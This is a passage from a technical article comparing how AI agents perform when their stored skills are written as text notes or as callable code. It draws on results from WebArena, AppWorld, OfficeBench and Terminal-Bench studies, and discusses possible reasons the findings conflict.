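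As in AWM, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, because the agent has no access to the benchmark's grader. ASI then removes any steps that caused errors and has the model write short Python functions from the rest. Here the model writes one function to open the list of reviews and another to search it. It also rewrites the original attempt to call the new functions.

Before testing this rewritten attempt, ASI removes every basic action after the last function call. Otherwise the attempt would still end with the answer "2" and look successful even if both functions did nothing. ASI runs the shortened attempt on the website and lets the agent finish the task. It stores the functions only if three conditions hold: the model judges the new attempt successful, the attempt uses at least one new function, and every call to a function changes the page. From then on, the agent can call these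 functions as it can click or type.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent completed 40.4% of WebArena's tasks using ASI, 36.3% using AWM and 32.7% with no skills. ASI also needed fewer steps per task (5.0, against 5.9 for AWM), because one function call can replace several clicks. ASI had the highest completion rate on each of the five websites, but on tasks that involve more than one site it only matched the agent without skills. Its lead over AWM was about 33 tasks out of 812. If the two sets of results were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time, but both methods were tested on the same tasks, so the evidence is probably somewhat stronger.

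To find out where the gain came from, the researchers ran four versions on the shopping site, which has 187 tasks.

| What the agent had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Untested text, to read | 32.6% |
| Tested functions, to read but not call | 36.4% |
| The same tested functions rewritten as text, to read | 39.0% |
| Tested functions, to call | 40.1% |

The second version did worse than the third because agents kept trying to call functions they could only read. The last two versions differed by only two completed tasks, so written instructions did almost as well as callable functions, provided the instructions described functions that had passed the test. In this experiment, code seems to have been useful mainly because the researchers could run it to find out whether a procedure worked.

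The size of that benefit is less clear. The 6.4-point gain assumes that untested text scored 32.6% on the shopping site, but in the main results that is the score of the agent with no skills, and AWM scored 34.8%. If 34.8% is the right figure for untested text, the gain was 4.2 points. The tested skills also differed from AWM's in ways other than testing. Each of ASI's functions did one thing, while one of AWM's routines combined searching for a product with adding it to a wish list, which makes it a poor guide for adding a product to a shopping cart.

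Code's advantage grew on longer jobs. Wang and colleagues combined several tasks into one request, such as adding five products to a cart, and measured the share of the parts that the agent completed. ASI averaged 80.2%, AWM 59.5% and the agent without skills 41.3%. On a request to change two addresses, ASI needed 4 steps and AWM 27, while the agent without skills reached the 50-step limit without finishing. The researchers designed these requests to show the benefits of calling functions repeatedly, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary work.

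### Moving to other websites

A function that clicks through one website may fail on another. To test this, Wang and colleagues took skills from three simulated sites and gave the agent ten information-seeking tasks on a real site of the same kind.

| Skills learned on | Tested on | No skills | AWM | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shop | Target | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Simulated forum | Reddit | 40.0% | 56.7% | 76.7% |
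| OpenStreetMap | Google Maps | 63.3% | 100.0% | 93.3% |

ASI's product search function still worked on Target. Its sorting function didn't, because it used a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar instead. The agent usually noticed when a function didn't work and avoided it, and it could still sort the products by clicking. So ASI held up partly because the agent wasn't forced to use its code.

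With so few tasks, ASI's lead over AWM in success rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), though ASI used significantly fewer steps. When the agent could also update its skills on the new sites, AWM's score on Reddit rose to 63.3%, while ASI's scores stayed the same.

### Text ahead across eleven models

*Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader comparison, with eleven models and three benchmarks. AppWorld has agents operate simulated apps through Python, OfficeBench covers work with email and documents, and KramaBench contains data-science problems. After each piece of work, the agent stored one skill, either a text note or a Python function. Before later work, it received up to five stored skills whose descriptions matched that work. It could read the functions as well as call them.

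The researchers also varied how much work each skill covered. Some agents stored one skill for a whole task, while others split the task into subtasks and stored one skill for each. For a request to order all the weightlifting benches in a shopping cart, the whole-task function kept the product name as its default argument. The subtask functions for logging in, filtering the cart and placing the order worked for any product.

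| Source of each skill | No skills | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| A subtask | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

Agents did better with text skills than with code skills, by 2.9 points for whole-task skills and 1.4 for subtask skills. Whole-task skills made agents do worse than they did with no skills, by 1.2 points for text and 4.1 for code. Subtask skills helped, but those written as code added only half a point. When the researchers repeated the experiment with four of the models and a different task order, the average effects had the same direction and roughly the same size.

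GPT-OSS-120B accounts for much of the gap between text and code for whole-task skills. On AppWorld, it completed 27.3% of tasks without skills but only 1.0% with whole-task functions. In 69% of tasks with those functions, it called a stored function once and ended the task within two steps. Without skills, it stopped that early in only 0.2% of tasks, and it did so just as rarely with subtask functions. Excluding this model shrinks text's lead over code from 2.9 points to about 1.7.

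Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the eleven, did better with code in some cases. On AppWorld it completed 77.5% of the tasks with subtask functions, 72.4% with subtask notes and 68.3% with neither. It also did better with code on OfficeBench, by 2.7 points. But whole-task functions cut its AppWorld score from 68.1% to 52.3%. Code therefore raised its AppWorld score by about 9 points or lowered it by about 16, depending on how much work each function covered.

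### Why the results might conflict

The two experiments differ most obviously in whether skills were tested before being stored. ASI stores a function only after a successful trial, while Feng and colleagues' agents stored skills whether or not the task had succeeded. Between 75% and 83% of these skills came from tasks the agent had failed, with the highest share for whole-task functions. The agents deleted functions that wouldn't load, but a function can load and still do the wrong thing.

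There is good evidence that failed attempts are poor sources for skills. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the survey's) tested SKILL.md files written from different mixtures of successful and failed runs. On the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent completed 75.5% of trials with skills from five successful runs, 51.6% with skills from five failed runs and 59.4% with no skills. Skills written only from failed runs did worse than no skills in all six combinations of two agents and three benchmarks.

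These skills were all text, so the result explains why Feng and colleagues' skills helped so little, but not why the code did worse than the text. Plausibly, the code did worse because an agent can notice a mistake in a note and work around it, as agents sometimes did with the flawed packages described earlier, while a function carries out its mistake in full. This is conjecture, and testing it would require repeating the comparison with a trial run before storage.

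Jiang and colleagues also compared their SKILL.md files with cleaned-up records of the same runs, which they call workflow memory. Agents succeeded in 61.9% of trials with the skills, 55.9% with the records and 59.1% with neither. The gap between skills and records was 6.06 percentage points (95% interval 0.76 to 11.36). This result concerns how much an agent benefits from a short procedure compared with a long record. Both forms are prose, so it is not evidence that code works better than text like AWM's. Agents with the records also ran out of time more often, in 10.6% of cases compared with 4.4% for agents with skills.

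Whether the agent can call a skill also matters, but it can't explain the conflict on its own. On ASI's shopping tasks, agents scored 3.7 points higher when they could call the functions than when they could only read them. Feng and colleagues' agents could call their functions too, yet they did worse with them, and GPT-OSS-120B's collapse came from calling one.

The amount of work in each function is a more promising explanation. Feng and colleagues list ASI among the methods that learn from whole tasks, but its prompt asks for functions of two to five steps and allows several per task. Its functions are therefore closer to Feng and colleagues' subtask skills, where the gap between text and code is smaller. To test the effect of size directly, they gave the subtask library to the agent that normally uses whole-task skills, and its success rate rose by 9.9 points on average across two models.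 This shows that smaller skills are better in either form, but it doesn't show that size reverses which of text and code does better.

The variety of the tasks may also matter. Many WebArena tasks share templates, and both AWM and ASI learn separately for each website, so a function such as `search_product` is reused often. Wang, Mao and colleagues tested AWM on a subset with only one task per template, and it still completed 33.2%. ASI has had no such test, so it is unclear how much its functions benefited from the repetition.

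Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure how widely a skill applies, using the similarity between its description and each task. Their score has two parts:

- Specificity is the probability that the skill is closer to its nearest task than two randomly chosen tasks are to each other.
- Abstractness is exp(*H*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of tasks and *H* is the entropy of the skill's similarities after a softmax turns them into probabilities. It is close to 1 if the skill is about equally relevant to every task.

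A skill's utility is the product of its abstractness and specificity scores. A note that fits one task perfectly loses points on abstractness, and a vague one that fits nothing loses points on specificity. Text skills scored higher than code skills on every benchmark, and agents succeeded more often on tasks for which they had retrieved higher-scoring skills. When the researchers split each library in half by score, agents succeeded more often with the higher-scoring half in all six comparisons, though some differences were under a point.

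This supports the idea that text did better because it was more general, but only indirectly. The test with split libraries averaged text and code together. The score also depends on the description, not the function, so a broken function with a good description would score well.

Two other explanations have weaker support. One is that stronger models make better use of code, as CodeAct's results suggested for actions in general. Feng and colleagues found no significant link between a model's success without skills and its preference for code or text (ρ = 0.23, p = 0.47), but eleven models are too few to rule out a modest link, and ASI's main comparison used a single model from 2024. The other is that the agents had more trouble finding code skills. This is probably wrong, since whole-task functions matched their own source task 88.1% of the time, compared with 75.6% for text notes.

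Finally, code may be more likely to fail outside the case it came from. Jiang and colleagues claim this in their survey but don't test it. ASI's sorting function and the whole-task function with a product name built in are both examples. But *SkillCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which agents save and reuse their own code, found that functions from easy tasks usually kept working on harder ones. Calls to saved functions ran successfully 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 68% for single-use scripts with every value hard-coded. The underlying tools stayed the same across these tasks, though, whereas they would change if a website were redesigned.

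### Fixed steps and room to adapt

Several of these explanations rest on a trade-off that the AWM researchers found when they turned workflows into functions. A function for booking flights types the departure city, the destination and the dates in a fixed order. But when a user types "New York", many travel sites open a list of nearby airports and wait for a choice. The function can't respond to a list its author didn't plan for, but an agent that reads the same steps one at a time sees the list and picks an airport.

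Reading the steps has drawbacks too. The agent has to work out every click again, which is why AWM took so long to change the two addresses. It can also make mistakes when it adapts a skill. Jiang, Huang and colleagues found that agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of runs with a skill, often because they followed a plausible instruction mechanically or missed a condition.

Short functions are a compromise, because the agent sees the result of each one before it calls the next. If the company uses separate `redact` and `upload` functions instead of the single `share` program, there is again a risk that the agent uploads the original file. But the agent can also open the redacted copy, notice that a column called `mobile` still contains telephone numbers, and run `redact` again.

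Some researchers give the agent both forms. *WebXSkill* (2026) gives web agents skills that pair a program with written guidance for each step. It argues that agents need the program to carry out actions and the guidance to understand and repair a call that fails halfway. *SKILL.nb* (2026) turns only part of a workflow into code, checks conditions before and after the code runs, and returns to the written steps if the code is missing or unreliable.

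This mixed form completed 38.4% of 258 hard tasks from a checked version of WebArena, more than the same system with only text or only code. The interval around that figure is 32.6% to 44.4%, so the ranking isn't certain. The system went back to written instructions in 18.0% of the tasks, and someone who had read only the code would have known little about what the agent did in those.
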